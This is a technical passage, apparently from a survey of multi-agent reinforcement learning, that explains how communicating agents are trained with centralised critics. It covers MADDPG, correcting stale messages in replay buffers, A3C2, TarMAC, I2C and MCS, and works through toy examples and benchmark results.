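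The slow copies prolong the error. The receiver's slow copy starts at $0.5$. If the receiver stays at $-0.5$, the copy covers 1% of the remaining distance per update, so it remains positive for 68 updates. During that time, the critic's slope has the wrong sign even if the critic fits its targets perfectly. With one update every 100 environment steps, this lasts 6,800 steps. Faster copies would shorten the delay but make the critic's targets less stable.

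This is an extreme case, because at $w = v = 0.5$ the receiver's own gradient is also $+0.75$, so ordinary learning would move it away from the reversal. If $v$ had only drifted to 0.4, the true gradient would be 0.64 and the outdated 0.75 would still have the right sign. With discrete symbols, a comparable reversal happens when a listener starts going to the blue landmark in response to a symbol that used to send it to the red one.

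A centralised critic only partly solves the problem of changing teammates. The agents' current actions determine the probabilities of the next state, but the return also depends on later actions, and a message affects the return only through those. The critic therefore has to keep relearning a message's value as long as the receiver's policy is changing.

### Results on the speaker-listener task

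Lowe and colleagues trained each method for 25,000 episodes with 10 random seeds. DDPG is the closest comparison to their method because it uses the same kind of actor update but gives each critic only its own agent's observation and action.

| Method | How it learns | Targets reached | Average distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | Pathwise gradient, centralised critics | 84.0% | 0.133 |
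| DDPG | Pathwise gradient, separate critics | 32.0% | 0.456 |
| DQN | Q-learning | 24.8% | 0.754 |
| TRPO | Policy gradient with limited step size | 20.6% | 1.573 |
| Actor-critic | Score-function gradient, separate critics | 17.2% | 2.071 |
| REINFORCE | Score-function gradient, sampled returns | 13.6% | 3.333 |

In the DDPG example that Lowe and colleagues illustrate, the speaker always sends the same message and the listener moves to the middle. REINFORCE listeners ended up seven times as far from the target as DDPG listeners on average, so many of them probably failed in a different way and never settled in the middle.

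The percentages are the share of episodes in which the listener reached the target, not the share of training runs that produced a working protocol. A listener that has learned the right behaviour sometimes hovers just outside the target, and one that heads for the middle sometimes ends up close enough by luck. So the 16% of episodes in which MADDPG's listener missed the target are not all failures of communication.

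The gap looks smaller in a later comparison, *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), which measured the best average return over five seeds, where values closer to zero are better. On the speaker-listener task, MADDPG reached $-13.56$, and two methods with separate critics did about as well, IA2C with $-12.60$ and IPPO with $-13.10$. However, those two had 20 million steps of experience and MADDPG had two million, because the researchers gave more data to methods that cannot reuse old experience. Independent Q-learning, which also had two million steps, reached only $-18.36$.

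The same benchmark gives a cleaner test of the centralised critic, because it includes versions of IA2C and IPPO that differ mainly in whether they have one. The centralised critic improved IA2C from $-12.60$ to $-10.71$ and IPPO from $-13.10$ to $-10.68$. Results also varied much less between runs, with the 95% confidence intervals narrowing from about $\pm 3.5$ to less than $\pm 0.4$. With only five seeds, the difference between IA2C and the best method was not statistically significant. A centralised critic does not guarantee good results, since COMA also has one and did worst of all, at $-30.40$.

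MAPPO, the centralised version of IPPO, had the best result. It uses score-function updates, which don't require the critic's gradient with respect to a message. Amato writes that researchers no longer use MADDPG widely, although many later methods have adopted its centralised critic.

MADDPG's actors also have no memory, since they choose each action from the latest observation alone. Ahilan and Dayan consider this sufficient for common tasks in the particle environment, because the observations already contain quantities such as velocity. However, memory still seems to help. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) compared policies with and without memory on three particle tasks. Memory raised the return on the speaker-listener task by 14.84, the largest gain of the three.

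Tessera and colleagues also measured how well one agent's past predicts another's next action, after accounting for the second agent's own past. With MAPPO, this influence was strongest in the speaker-listener task, where it ran from speaker to listener and explained more than 15% of the uncertainty about the listener's actions. The measure captures statistical dependence, which is weaker evidence of causal influence than changing a message and observing what the listener does.

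### Old messages in the replay buffer

MADDPG needs less data because it trains on stored experience, but stored messages go out of date. Foerster and colleagues trained RIAL without a replay buffer for the same reason. In Ahilan and Dayan's experiments, a typical run lasted 40,000 episodes of 25 steps, or one million steps, and the buffer could hold ten million steps. Nothing was discarded, so at the end of training the algorithm could still draw messages from the first episode.

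The damage is mostly to the receiver's training. Suppose the sender in the number game used $w = 1$ for the first half of training and now uses $w = -1$. Half of the stored messages equal $s$ and the other half equal $-s$. A receiver trained on this mixture has the average reward

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(v - 1)^2 + (v + 1)^2\big] = -(v^2 + 1),$$

which is highest at $v = 0$. The old records cancel the new ones, and the receiver does best to ignore the messages, although the current sender has a perfectly good code that calls for $v = -1$.

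*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an existing remedy, which is to store a fingerprint, such as the training iteration, with each record so that the learner can tell old data from new. Ahilan and Dayan instead rewrite the stored messages, which they can do because a message changes only what the receiver observes. To correct a message, they need only the sender's current policy and a model of the channel. If they changed a stored movement, they would also have to work out where everything in the environment would have ended up.

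When the algorithm trains agent $i$ on a stored step, the correction works as follows:

1. It retrieves what the other agents observed when they sent their messages.
2. It runs their current policies on those observations to produce new messages:
$$\hat{m}_{-i,t} \sim \pi_{-i}(\,\cdot \mid o_{-i,t}).$$
3. It passes the new messages through the channel model to find what agent $i$ would have received:
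$$\hat{o}^{\,m}_{i,t+1} \sim p(\,\cdot \mid \hat{m}_{-i,t}).$$
4. It puts these into agent $i$'s observation in place of the old messages, and leaves the physical observations, movements and environmental rewards unchanged.

Because messages arrive one step late, the algorithm also retrieves the preceding step to correct the message that agent $i$ had received. In most experiments, the channel model copied the message. In the number game, the correction replaces every old message with $-s$, and the best receiver is again $v = -1$.

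The sender's own training keeps the original message and the receivers' original observation of it, because the sender's critic has to connect the message with what followed. Replacing the message would break this link.

Ahilan and Dayan tested the method on the speaker-listener task with five landmarks instead of three, using 20 seeds. Plain MADDPG levelled off at a reward equivalent to reliably reaching about four of the five targets. MAAC, a related algorithm whose critic learns which agents' information to weight most heavily, also didn't fully solve the task. With the correction, both algorithms reached all five targets more often.

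Giving the critic the training iteration as a fingerprint did not help MADDPG. Only the critic received this input, so the listener's actor still trained on the old messages unchanged.

Individual runs with the correction often jumped from four targets to five, while plain MADDPG changed slowly. Ahilan and Dayan suspect that the correction lets the listener adapt to an improvement in the speaker's code before the speaker loses it. In a competitive experiment that fits this explanation, two allies tried to communicate without a secret key while an adversary listened in. When neither side used the correction, the allies gained no advantage. When only the allies used it, they kept changing their code faster than the adversary could follow, and the adversary did worse than random guessing.

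### Lost messages

In another test on the five-landmark task, the channel randomly dropped 25% of messages, and the listener received zeros in their place. The corrected version again beat plain MADDPG when the channel model also dropped a quarter of the new messages. When the channel model had no message loss, early learning was faster but final performance was about the same as plain MADDPG's, so the correction depends on a reasonably accurate model of the channel.

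The lost messages did little to stop the listener from learning a good policy. It observes its own velocity, so it may have learned to keep going when no message arrived. Listeners trained with losses were also much more robust to lost messages than those trained on a perfect channel.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* describes another way to train for such channels. The method stores each message in the replay buffer along with the status of its link. An additional reward encourages receivers to base their actions on messages that arrived intact and discourages them from relying on damaged ones.

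### Chains of senders

A single correction isn't enough when senders also receive messages. Suppose speaker A informs speaker B, who informs a listener. To update B's message, the algorithm runs B's current policy on B's stored observation, which still contains an old message from A, so B's new message responds to outdated information.

The ordered correction goes back several steps and works forwards. It computes A's new message, puts it into B's next observation, and then computes B's message. Each link in the chain takes one time step, so a longer chain requires going back further. The method is exact if the messages never travel in a loop. If they do, an exact correction has to start from the beginning of the episode.

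Ahilan and Dayan tested this with three speakers in a chain and a listener that had to find one of four coloured landmarks. Each speaker knew a different colour that was not the target. The first had to pass its colour to the second, and the second had to pass both excluded colours to the third, which meant distinguishing six possible pairs. The third could then work out the target and tell the listener.

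Over 20 seeds, plain MADDPG learned very slowly and performed poorly, and the single correction brought no clear improvement. The ordered version learned much faster and reached a higher average reward. When applied to messages from before training, the ordered version also fully reproduced the correlations between the trained speakers' messages, while the single correction recovered only part of them.

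All these experiments used policies without memory and communication without loops. Correcting stored messages can also mislead receivers when agents announce their plans. Suppose a robot once signalled "left" and then went left, but its current policy would signal "right" in the same situation. The corrected record would pair the signal "right" with the stored movement to the left, and a receiver trained on it would learn that the signal is unreliable. Ahilan and Dayan suggest taking the stored movements into account when generating the new message.

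### Larger teams

Every MADDPG critic receives the observations and actions of all $n$ agents, so its input grows in proportion to the number of agents. Since there are $n$ critics, the total computation in their first layers grows with $n^2$. Lowe and colleagues noted the growing input in 2017 and suggested a critic that receives input only from agents in a certain neighbourhood.

*Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (Jensen and Goppelsroeder, 2026) introduces such a version, called MADDPG-K. At each step, it calculates the distances between all pairs of agents and stores each agent's $k$ nearest neighbours in the replay buffer. Each agent's critic then receives only the data of that agent and its neighbours, in order of distance. With 50 agents and 20 numbers per agent, the original critic has 1,000 inputs, while a critic with two neighbours has 60. The number of distances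 still grows with $n^2$, but 50 agents have only 1,225 pairs, and calculating a distance takes far less computation than a pass through a neural network. In the paper's timing test, MADDPG-K took less time than the original as teams grew, and the gap widened beyond 45 agents.

They compared the rewards over 10 runs with two neighbours per critic. In a cooperative task where agents spread out to cover landmarks, the two algorithms performed almost identically with three agents, where the two neighbours are the only other agents. With five, seven and nine agents, the smaller critics learned faster and reached higher rewards. The advantage was largest with five agents and shrank with larger teams, and Jensen and Goppelsroeder expect the full critic to do better at some team size because the smaller one discards too much information. Part of the gain may come from sorting the neighbours by distance,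 which the original critic doesn't do. In an adversarial task with the same team sizes, they found no significant difference.

None of these tasks required agents to send messages. For a sender, the nearest agents may be the wrong ones to include. If a speaker directs a listener on the far side of the map, a critic limited to the speaker's neighbours has no information about the listener's position, which affects how much a message is worth. Defining neighbours by who receives whose messages would avoid this. Jensen and Goppelsroeder propose replacing physical distance with a learned measure of how closely agents are related, for tasks where position matters less.

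## Passing the gradient through the receiver's policy

MADDPG's critic has to learn from experience how receivers respond to a message, although the training program already has the weights of every receiver's actor. Actor-critic methods can instead pass a gradient through the receiver to the sender, as DIAL does, but through the receiver's policy rather than a Q-network. The critic then only has to evaluate the receiver's action.

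### From the action back to the message

Suppose a sender observes $o_s$ and sends $m = g_\theta(o_s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of its network. The receiver observes $o_r$ and takes the action $a = \mu_\phi(o_r, m)$. A centralised critic estimates the return $Q(\mathbf{x}, a)$ from the team's information $\mathbf{x}$ and this action. A change in $\theta$ changes the message, the new message changes the action, and the new action changes the estimate. The chain rule multiplies these effects:

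$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial m}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta}\right].$$

The sender's gradient is the product of three derivatives. The critic supplies $\partial Q/\partial a$, the effect of the receiver's action on the estimated return. The receiver's actor supplies $\partial a/\partial m$, the effect of the message on that action, and the sender's network supplies $\partial m/\partial\theta$, the effect of the sender's parameters on the message. If several agents receive the message, the algorithm sums this product over them. The receiver's own update also uses $\partial Q/\partial a$ but multiplies it by $\partial a/\partial\phi$, where $\phi$ denotes the receiver's parameters, so one backward pass can train both agents.

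MADDPG estimates the same effect in another way. If a message arrives one step after the agent sends it and matters only through the receiver's next action $a'$, an accurate critic satisfies

$$\frac{\partial Q_t}{\partial m} = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial Q_{t+1}}{\partial a'}\,\frac{\partial a'}{\partial m}\right].$$

MADDPG takes the left-hand side from its critic. Passing the gradient through the receiver's policy gives the expression in brackets, which needs the critic's gradient only with respect to an ordinary action. Unlike MADDPG, this method requires a channel that is differentiable during training. An algorithm that used both gradients would count the message's effect twice.

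### A critic that only scales the update

If the receiver chooses among discrete actions, such as turning left or right, $\partial Q/\partial a$ doesn't exist. But the receiver's policy $\pi_\phi(a \mid o_r, m)$ is a set of probabilities, and these change smoothly with the message. The expected return for a given situation is

$$\sum_a \pi_\phi(a \mid o_r, m)\, Q(\mathbf{x}, a),$$

where only the probabilities depend on $m$. Differentiating them and using $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ gives the score-function form:

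$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Q(\mathbf{x}, a)\;\nabla_m \log \pi_\phi(a \mid o_r, m)\;\frac{\partial m}{\partial\theta}\,\right].$$

Here the receiver's policy gives the direction of the update, and the critic's value $Q$ sets its size and sign. A positive $Q$ changes the message to make the receiver's action more likely, and a negative $Q$ does the opposite. The algorithm does not differentiate the critic, so errors in the critic's slopes do no harm as long as its values are right. The message still has to be continuous, because the formula contains a derivative with respect to $m$.

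When the gradient passes through the receiver's policy, the sender can always send the same message for a given observation, because the receiver samples different actions and their results can be compared. Applying the score-function gradient to the message itself would require the sender to try different messages and compare their results.

### Both agents learning in the number game

In the number game, the critic for the receiver's answer is $Q = -(a - s)^2$. With $w = v = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, the message is 0.5 and the answer is 0.25. The critic's slope with respect to the answer is $-2(0.25 - 1) = 1.5$. Multiplying this by $\partial a/\partial m = v = 0.5$ and $\partial m/\partial w = s = 1$ gives the sender a gradient of 0.75. The receiver's gradient is $1.5 \times m = 0.75$. Both gradients are the same for $s = -1$. One step of size 0.1 moves both parameters to 0.575 and raises the expected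 reward from $-0.5625$ to about $-0.448$.

For the score-function form, suppose the receiver adds normal noise with variance 1 to its answer. Then $\nabla_m \log\pi = (a - vm)\,v$. The noise lowers the average reward to $-1.5625$, which can serve as a baseline. The table gives the sender's update for two possible answers when $s = 1$.

| Answer $a$ | Reward | $\nabla_m \log \pi$ | Update without baseline | Update with baseline |
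|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | −0.0625 | 0.5 | −0.031 | 0.75 |
| −0.75 | −3.0625 | −0.5 | 1.531 | 0.75 |

Without the baseline, the good answer produces a small update in the wrong direction, and the bad answer produces a large one in the right direction. The two updates average 0.75, the same as the pathwise gradient. With the baseline, each of these two answers gives 0.75 by itself, although other answers would give different values.

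Passing the gradient through the receiver's policy also works better after the sudden reversal that made MADDPG's critic wrong. If the receiver switches to $v = -0.5$, its answer to the message 0.5 is $-0.25$. The critic's slope at this answer is 2.5, and multiplying by the new $v$ gives $-1.25$, which is the true gradient. MADDPG's outdated critic would still give $+0.75$. The critic of answers doesn't need to change, because the value of an answer in this game doesn't depend on how the receiver arrived at it. In longer tasks, the value of an action also depends on what the agents do later, so even this critic can become outdated.

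However, agents that start at $w = v = 0$ still can't learn, because the receiver's gradient, $2w(1 - vw)$, and the sender's, $2v(1 - vw)$, are both zero there. In the score-function form, each individual estimate is also zero there, so random answers from the receiver don't help.

The point is a saddle because the expected reward rises if $w$ and $v$ move away from zero with the same sign and falls if they move with opposite signs. Near zero, each step of size 0.1 increases the sum $w + v$ by about 20% and shrinks the difference $w - v$ by about 20%. Starting from $w = v = 0.01$, the parameters take 23 steps to pass 0.5. Starting from $w = 0.01$ and $v = -0.01$, they sum to exactly zero and both shrink towards zero. Random initial weights are unlikely to sum to exactly zero, but the agents can still spend a long time near the saddle before the reward improves noticeably.

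### The A3C2 algorithm

Simões, Lau and Reis, in *Multi Agent Deep Learning with Cooperative Communication*, used the score-function form in their algorithm A3C2. It extends A3C, a single-agent method in which several worker processes run their own copies of the environment and update one shared set of networks. In A3C2, each agent has three networks. The actor maps the agent's observation and received messages to action probabilities, the communication network outputs a message, and the critic estimates the return. The agent needs the critic only during training.

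Each worker repeats these steps:

1. It copies the shared weights of all the networks. At the start of an episode, each actor receives a default value in place of messages, which was all zeros in the experiments.
2. Each communication network computes a message from the agent's observation and the messages it has just received. Each actor uses the same inputs and samples an action.
3. The worker delivers the messages for the next step and records who received what from whom in a communication map. The map is necessary because some messages reach only nearby agents and others may get lost.
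4. The environment carries out the actions and returns each agent's reward and next observation. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the episode ends or the worker has a full batch.
5. Working backwards through the batch, the worker computes each agent's return with $R \leftarrow r + \gamma R$. It starts from zero if the episode has ended and otherwise from the critic's estimate $V(o)$.
6. It computes the critic's squared error, $(R - V(o))^2$, and the actor's objective, $\log\pi(a \mid o, m)\,(R - V(o))$, with an additional term meant to encourage random behaviour.
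7. It differentiates each receiver's objective with respect to the messages that the receiver used. Apart from the term for random behaviour, this gives
$$\big(R - V(o)\big)\,\nabla_m \log\pi(a \mid o, m).$$
8. It looks up the sender of each message in the communication map and returns this derivative to the sender's previous step, when it sent the message. If several agents received the message, the worker adds or averages their derivatives.
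9. It multiplies the result by the derivative of the message with respect to the communication network's parameters. Finally, it applies the gradients of all three networks to the shared weights.

The published pseudocode has two sign errors. It adds the gradient of the critic's squared error to the weights, which would make the critic less accurate, and the term for random behaviour has the opposite of its intended effect. A working version has to reverse both signs.

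If three receivers return the derivatives 0.6, 0.6 and $-0.3$, adding them in step 8 gives 0.9, while averaging gives 0.3. The sum follows from the chain rule when all agents share one reward. Simões and colleagues warn that adding can cause very large updates, while averaging is safer but slower. When the number of receivers varies, averaging also gives a message that reached one agent as much weight as one that reached ten.

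The derivative in step 7 covers only a message's effect on the receiver's next action. The receiver's next message may also depend on the message it received, but the pseudocode doesn't pass a gradient through that connection. An agent that only relays information would pass no gradient back to the agent before it. In Ahilan and Dayan's chain of speakers, the first speaker would learn nothing if the second could only talk. DIAL's gradient includes these longer chains.

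Another consequence is that the sender learns only from the receivers' rewards, not its own. This makes no difference in a cooperative team with a shared reward. But if an opponent could overhear the messages and the map listed it as a receiver, the algorithm would train the sender to help the opponent.

### Results, and the move to a centralised critic

On the speaker-listener task, A3C2's listener reached the target in 99.6% of episodes, with an average distance of 0.007. MADDPG's figures, 84.0% and 0.133, are identical to those in Lowe and colleagues' 2017 paper, so they probably come from there. A3C2's channel carried ten real numbers between $-1$ and 1, while MADDPG's speaker chose from a fixed set of symbols. No experiment trained the same channel both ways, so the improvement may not come from the gradient path alone.

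In this experiment, Simões and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.001 because the task rewards progress immediately. In MADDPG, a message's value first appears in the next step's reward, so this setting would shrink the message's gradient to a thousandth of its size. A3C2 instead takes the derivative at the step when the receiver acts and returns it to the sender without a discount.

They also built four tasks in which agents need information from each other. In one, 40 vehicles cross road intersections and can send a single number to others at the same intersection. Two separately trained teams learned opposite codes, one signalling that a vehicle intends to turn and the other that it intends to go straight. These correspond to the solutions $w = v = 1$ and $w = v = -1$ of the number game. Teams with a channel did far better than teams without one on all four tasks. They kept an advantage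 even when the channel lost half the messages, added noise and sometimes mixed messages together.

COMA, VDN and QMIX, which use centralised training but no communication, did not solve any of the four tasks, even though they had memory and their centralised critics received the environment's full state during training. So in these tasks, extra information during training did not make up for the lack of messages during execution.

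A3C2's own critic is local, since $V(o)$ receives only one agent's observation and no messages. Training is centralised only because derivatives pass between agents, as in DIAL. Simões and colleagues proposed a centralised value function as a next step, and Simões, Lau and Reis (2020) presented an algorithm with one, A3C3, in *Multi-agent actor centralized-critic with communication*.

Centralising the critic replaces $V(o)$ with an estimate based on the team's information, but does not change the gradient path through the receiver's actor. The sender can still benefit, as a variant of the number game shows. Suppose the environment adds 5 to the reward when $s = 1$ and subtracts 5 when $s = -1$, whatever the receiver answers. The receiver doesn't observe $s$, so its local critic can only predict the overall average of $-1.5625$. The two answers in the table above then give the sender updates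 of 3.25 and $-1.75$, instead of 0.75 each. These updates still average 0.75 but are much noisier. A centralised critic that receives $s$ can account for the added $\pm 5$, which returns both updates to 0.75.

### A centralised critic in TarMAC

*TarMAC* (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2019) combines a centralised critic with messages trained through the receiver. Each agent has a recurrent network whose hidden state $h$ summarises the agent's observations and received messages so far. The network uses $h$ to produce an environment action and a message, a continuous vector that arrives at the next step. Because the environment actions are discrete, the policy update is the score-function gradient given by Lowe and colleagues, but with hidden states instead of observations as inputs to the actor and the centralised critic.

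This gradient has no separate term for messages. They get their gradient because a receiver's hidden state depends on them, so differentiating $\log\pi$ also gives derivatives for the networks that wrote them. Receiver $j$ combines its incoming messages as

$$c_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ji}\, v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the content of agent $i$'s message and $\alpha_{ji}$ is an attention weight, which determines how much of it the receiver uses. For a given derivative with respect to $c_j$, the direct gradient for $v_i$ is $\alpha_{ji}$ times as large. A receiver that gives a message a weight of 0.9 thus returns nine times as much as one that gives it 0.1. The content of messages that receivers mostly ignore gets little training, which is a milder form of the stationary point in the number game.

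The recurrent network lets gradients pass through longer chains of messages than A3C2 does. A message changes the receiver's hidden state, which the receiver uses to compute its next message, so a later agent's derivative can pass back through the second message and the hidden state to the first message. All agents in the experiments shared one set of weights.

### Training the reader alone in I2C

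Not every message gradient reaches the sender. In the I2C method, which Ding, Huang and Lu (2020), in *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, introduced, an agent asks selected teammates for information and they reply with their observations or an encoding of them. A message encoder at the receiving end turns the replies $m$ into a vector $c$, which the policy uses together with the agent's own observation $o$. The main part of the encoder's gradient is

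$$\nabla_{\theta_e} J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(\mathbf{o}, \mathbf{a})\;\nabla_c \log\pi(a \mid c, o)\;\nabla_{\theta_e} c\,\big],$$

where $\theta_e$ stands for the encoder's parameters and $Q$ is a centralised critic of all the observations and actions. This is the same chain rule, but it ends at the receiver. The encoder learns how to read the replies, and this gradient doesn't change what the teammates send.

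Ding and colleagues also use the critic's values to calculate how likely each of the agent's actions should be given what its teammates are doing, with higher-valued actions being more likely. They then add a correction that penalises the difference between these probabilities and the agent's policy. The correction's gradient also passes through $c$ into the encoder.

A fixed message format avoids the joint discovery problem. If the sender in the number game always uses $w = 1$, the expected reward is $-(v - 1)^2$. At $v = 0$, the gradient for the receiver is 2, so the receiver can start learning at once. But the sender never learns to leave out useless information or to send something more helpful than its observation.

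Ding and colleagues compared the methods on a task where seven agents had to occupy seven landmarks and each saw only the three nearest agents and landmarks. Over 100 test episodes, TarMAC's agents occupied 0.88 landmarks on average, while MADDPG's agents, which had no communication channel, occupied 4.25. A gradient path from receiver to sender was evidently not enough here. Ding and colleagues suspect that TarMAC has difficulty when a team reward can't be divided into individual ones. A version of I2C in which agents always communicated with everyone in view reached 4.69, only slightly more than MADDPG. Full I2C reached 6.13, so most of its gain over MADDPG came from choosing whom to ask. These results come from only three training runs per method.

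### When the critic also reads the messages

In A3C2 and I2C, the critic does not take messages as input, so the critic's own training cannot change the messages. TarMAC's critic takes the agents' hidden states, which contain information from earlier messages, but Das and colleagues do not specify whether the critic's error also trains the networks that produced those states.

Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2025) explicitly use this additional path in *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-Task Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, MCS, trains one set of networks on several tasks at once. A shared encoder turns each agent's observation into a message. The receivers' policies and the critic both take the messages as input, and gradients from both reach the encoder. Another network predicts the agents' actions from their messages, and its error also trains the encoder.

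MCS also has a replay buffer, but it stores observations there rather than messages and computes new messages with the current encoder before each update. The receivers therefore never train on out-of-date messages, although the stored actions may be responses to old ones.

The effect of the critic's gradient on the messages depends on the objective being optimised. Zhu and colleagues write the main objective as the average of $\log\pi \times V$, where $V$ is the critic's estimate of the return. For discrete actions, $\log\pi$ is never positive, so increasing this objective through $V$ would push the messages towards lower estimated returns, which is presumably unintended. They also mention a separate critic loss but don't write it out. The usual choice is the squared difference between the estimate and the return. With that loss, the critic's gradient makes messages more useful for predicting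 the return, which may or may not help the receiver act.

The two aims can conflict in the number game if the bonus of $\pm 5$ is changed to vary independently of $s$, and the sender observes both but can include only one in its message. The critic receives only the message. If the message contains $s$, the receiver can answer correctly and the team earns 0 on average, but the critic cannot predict the bonus, so its squared error is 25. If the message contains the bonus, the receiver's best answer is 0 and the team earns $-1$ on average, but the critic predicts every reward exactly. The critic's loss is therefore lower for the message about the bonus, although that message is useless to the receiver.

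Prediction can also help a protocol get started. Suppose the receiver in the original game ignores messages and always answers 0.5. The reward is $-0.25$ for $s = 1$ and $-2.25$ for $s = -1$, so a critic that takes messages as input could predict the reward better if the messages contained $s$. Once the critic begins to use them, its gradient can train the sender while the gradient through the receiver's policy is still zero. The receiver can then learn from informative messages.

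Both examples require a critic that doesn't receive the sender's observation. In the general definition of MCS, the critic receives all the observations as well as the messages. Since the encoder computes the messages from those observations, they add almost no information for an ideal critic, and the critic's gradient would mostly reflect the limits of its network. In the pseudocode, however, each agent's value estimate uses only that agent's observation and its combined messages, so the messages may add a lot of information. They may also do so in methods without a centralised critic, such as the setting in *Reducing Variance Caused by Communication in Decentralized Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where a receiver's action-value function takes the receiver's own history and action together with the incoming messages.

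Zhu and colleagues tested MCS on a grid world, the battle game StarCraft and simulated football. In the grid world, an agent can collect a diamond only while a teammate stands on the button of the same colour. MCS clearly beat the other methods on the larger grid-world tasks, in StarCraft battles with mixed units and on average across the football tasks. In battles with a single type of unit, it did about as well as a method without communication.

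The ablations in the main experiments don't show whether the critic's gradient contributed, because every version kept the gradients from both the policy and the critic. Zhu and colleagues removed the mask that filters out unimportant messages, the action-prediction network, or both. Removing either slowed learning or lowered the win rate, and removing both hurt performance more. To separate the effects of the two gradients, an experiment would have to keep the messages as inputs to both networks and block the gradient from one network at a time.

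A combined loss can make it unclear which gradients reach the messages. *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) updates all the parameters, including the message network's, with the gradient of a policy loss plus a weighted critic loss. But its critic takes the global state and the agents' actions as inputs, so the critic loss has no obvious way to affect the messages unless the critic shares layers with the message network. *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (2026) also combines the two losses, but its critic takes all the agents' encoded observations, so the critic loss can change the messages if they come from the same encoder.

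The critic in *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* (2026) takes the agents' observations, contexts, actions and outgoing messages as input. It could therefore provide a gradient with respect to each message, as in MADDPG, in addition to any gradient through the receivers' policies.

*Dreamer-CPC* (2026) treats received messages as fixed inputs when it computes the actor and critic losses, so neither loss trains the sender through them. The messages are trained through the world model instead, which is a learned model of the environment. The agents practise in episodes simulated by this model and exchange messages at every simulated step.

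## Choosing what the critic sees

The critics described so far take different inputs. MADDPG's critic receives every observation and action, A3C2's receives one agent's observation, and TarMAC's receives hidden states that summarise the agents' histories. The team doesn't need the critic after training, so the critic can use any information available during training. Extra information can make the updates noisier, but a critic without the right information may give a sender no useful signal.

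### What each input contributes

| Critic's input | What it can teach a sender | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The sender's own history and message | The average value of each message, given what the sender knows | The receivers' situations, which look like random noise |
| The full state and all actions | How an action's value depends on the physical situation | What the receivers know or remember |
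| All current observations | Much the same, if the observations together reveal the state | What receivers with memory learned earlier |
| All histories | How a message's value depends on what each receiver already knows | Facts that no agent has observed |
| All histories and the state | How a message's value depends on both | Little in principle, but the updates are noisier |
| The receivers' responses to the message | Which responses are good | The message's own effect, unless the gradient also passes through the receivers' policies |
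| Messages in addition to all observations | The effect of random variation in the messages | Almost nothing new if the messages are deterministic |

The last row describes MCS in its general form, where the critic also receives the observations from which the encoder computes the messages. If each message is a fixed function of the sender's observation, then

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \mathbf{o}, \mathbf{m}] = \mathbb{E}[R \mid \mathbf{o}],$$

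where $\mathbf{o}$ stands for all the observations and $\mathbf{m}$ for all the messages. Reading the messages doesn't help an ideal critic predict the return, so its prediction loss puts little pressure on their content.

Random messages do add information, because the receiver responds to the message the sender drew, which the observations don't reveal.

### The same average gradient, with more noise

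Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared local and centralised critics mathematically. They assume that every critic has learned the exact values for the agents' current policies, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Under this assumption, an agent's local value is the average of the centralised one over everything the agent doesn't know:

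$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\,\big].$$

The other factor in the score-function gradient, $\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, depends only on $h_i$ and $a_i$. It therefore stays constant while one averages over the teammates:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\, \nabla \log \pi_i\,\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i]\, \nabla \log \pi_i\,\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q_i(h_i, a_i)\, \nabla \log \pi_i\,\big].$$

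Both critics give the same gradient on average. The local critic averages over the teammates' behaviour while it learns its values, whereas with the centralised critic this averaging happens during the policy updates.

Lyu and colleagues illustrate the result with the Climb Game, where two agents each choose one of three actions and receive the same reward.

| | Agent 1 chooses 1 | Agent 1 chooses 2 | Agent 1 chooses 3 |
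|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 chooses 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2 chooses 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2 chooses 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If both agents choose at random, action 1 earns agent 1 an average of $-6.33$ and action 3 earns it 3.67. A centralised critic assigns the best pair of actions its true value of 11, but agent 1's updates still average over agent 2's current choices, so they favour action 3, as they would with a local critic. Lyu and colleagues conclude that, in theory, centralising the critic does not produce better cooperation. A sender that samples its messages as actions has the same difficulty, because its updates value each symbol by its average result with the current receiver, even if the symbol would work well with a different one.

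The centralised critic also makes the updates noisier. Whenever agent 1 chooses action 1, the local critic gives $-6.33$, while the centralised critic gives 11, $-30$ or 0, with a variance of about 300. Lyu and colleagues prove that centralised critics increase the variance of the policy gradient in general.

The theorem is consistent with the earlier example, in which a centralised critic made A3C2's updates less noisy, because A3C2 uses its critic only as a baseline. It subtracts this baseline from a sampled return, which contains the noise whichever critic is used, and a better-informed baseline removes more of that noise. The theorem covers updates in which the critic's value replaces the return, and an exact local critic has already averaged the noise out of that value.

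In practice, critics are inexact, and a local critic has to relearn its values whenever teammates change their behaviour. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that a centralised critic should have less biased values, because it can adjust more easily to new policies, but that it produces noisier policy updates, so neither kind should always perform better. Easier value learning may explain why centralised critics improved IA2C and IPPO on the speaker-listener task, even though both kinds give the same expected gradients in theory.

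### An exception for gradients through the receiver

The equality holds for a sender that treats its message as an action. It can fail when the sender's gradient passes through the receiver's policy, because this gradient also contains $\partial m / \partial \theta$, which depends on what the sender observed. If the receiver's critic doesn't see that observation, it averages over it, which can remove the sender's learning signal.

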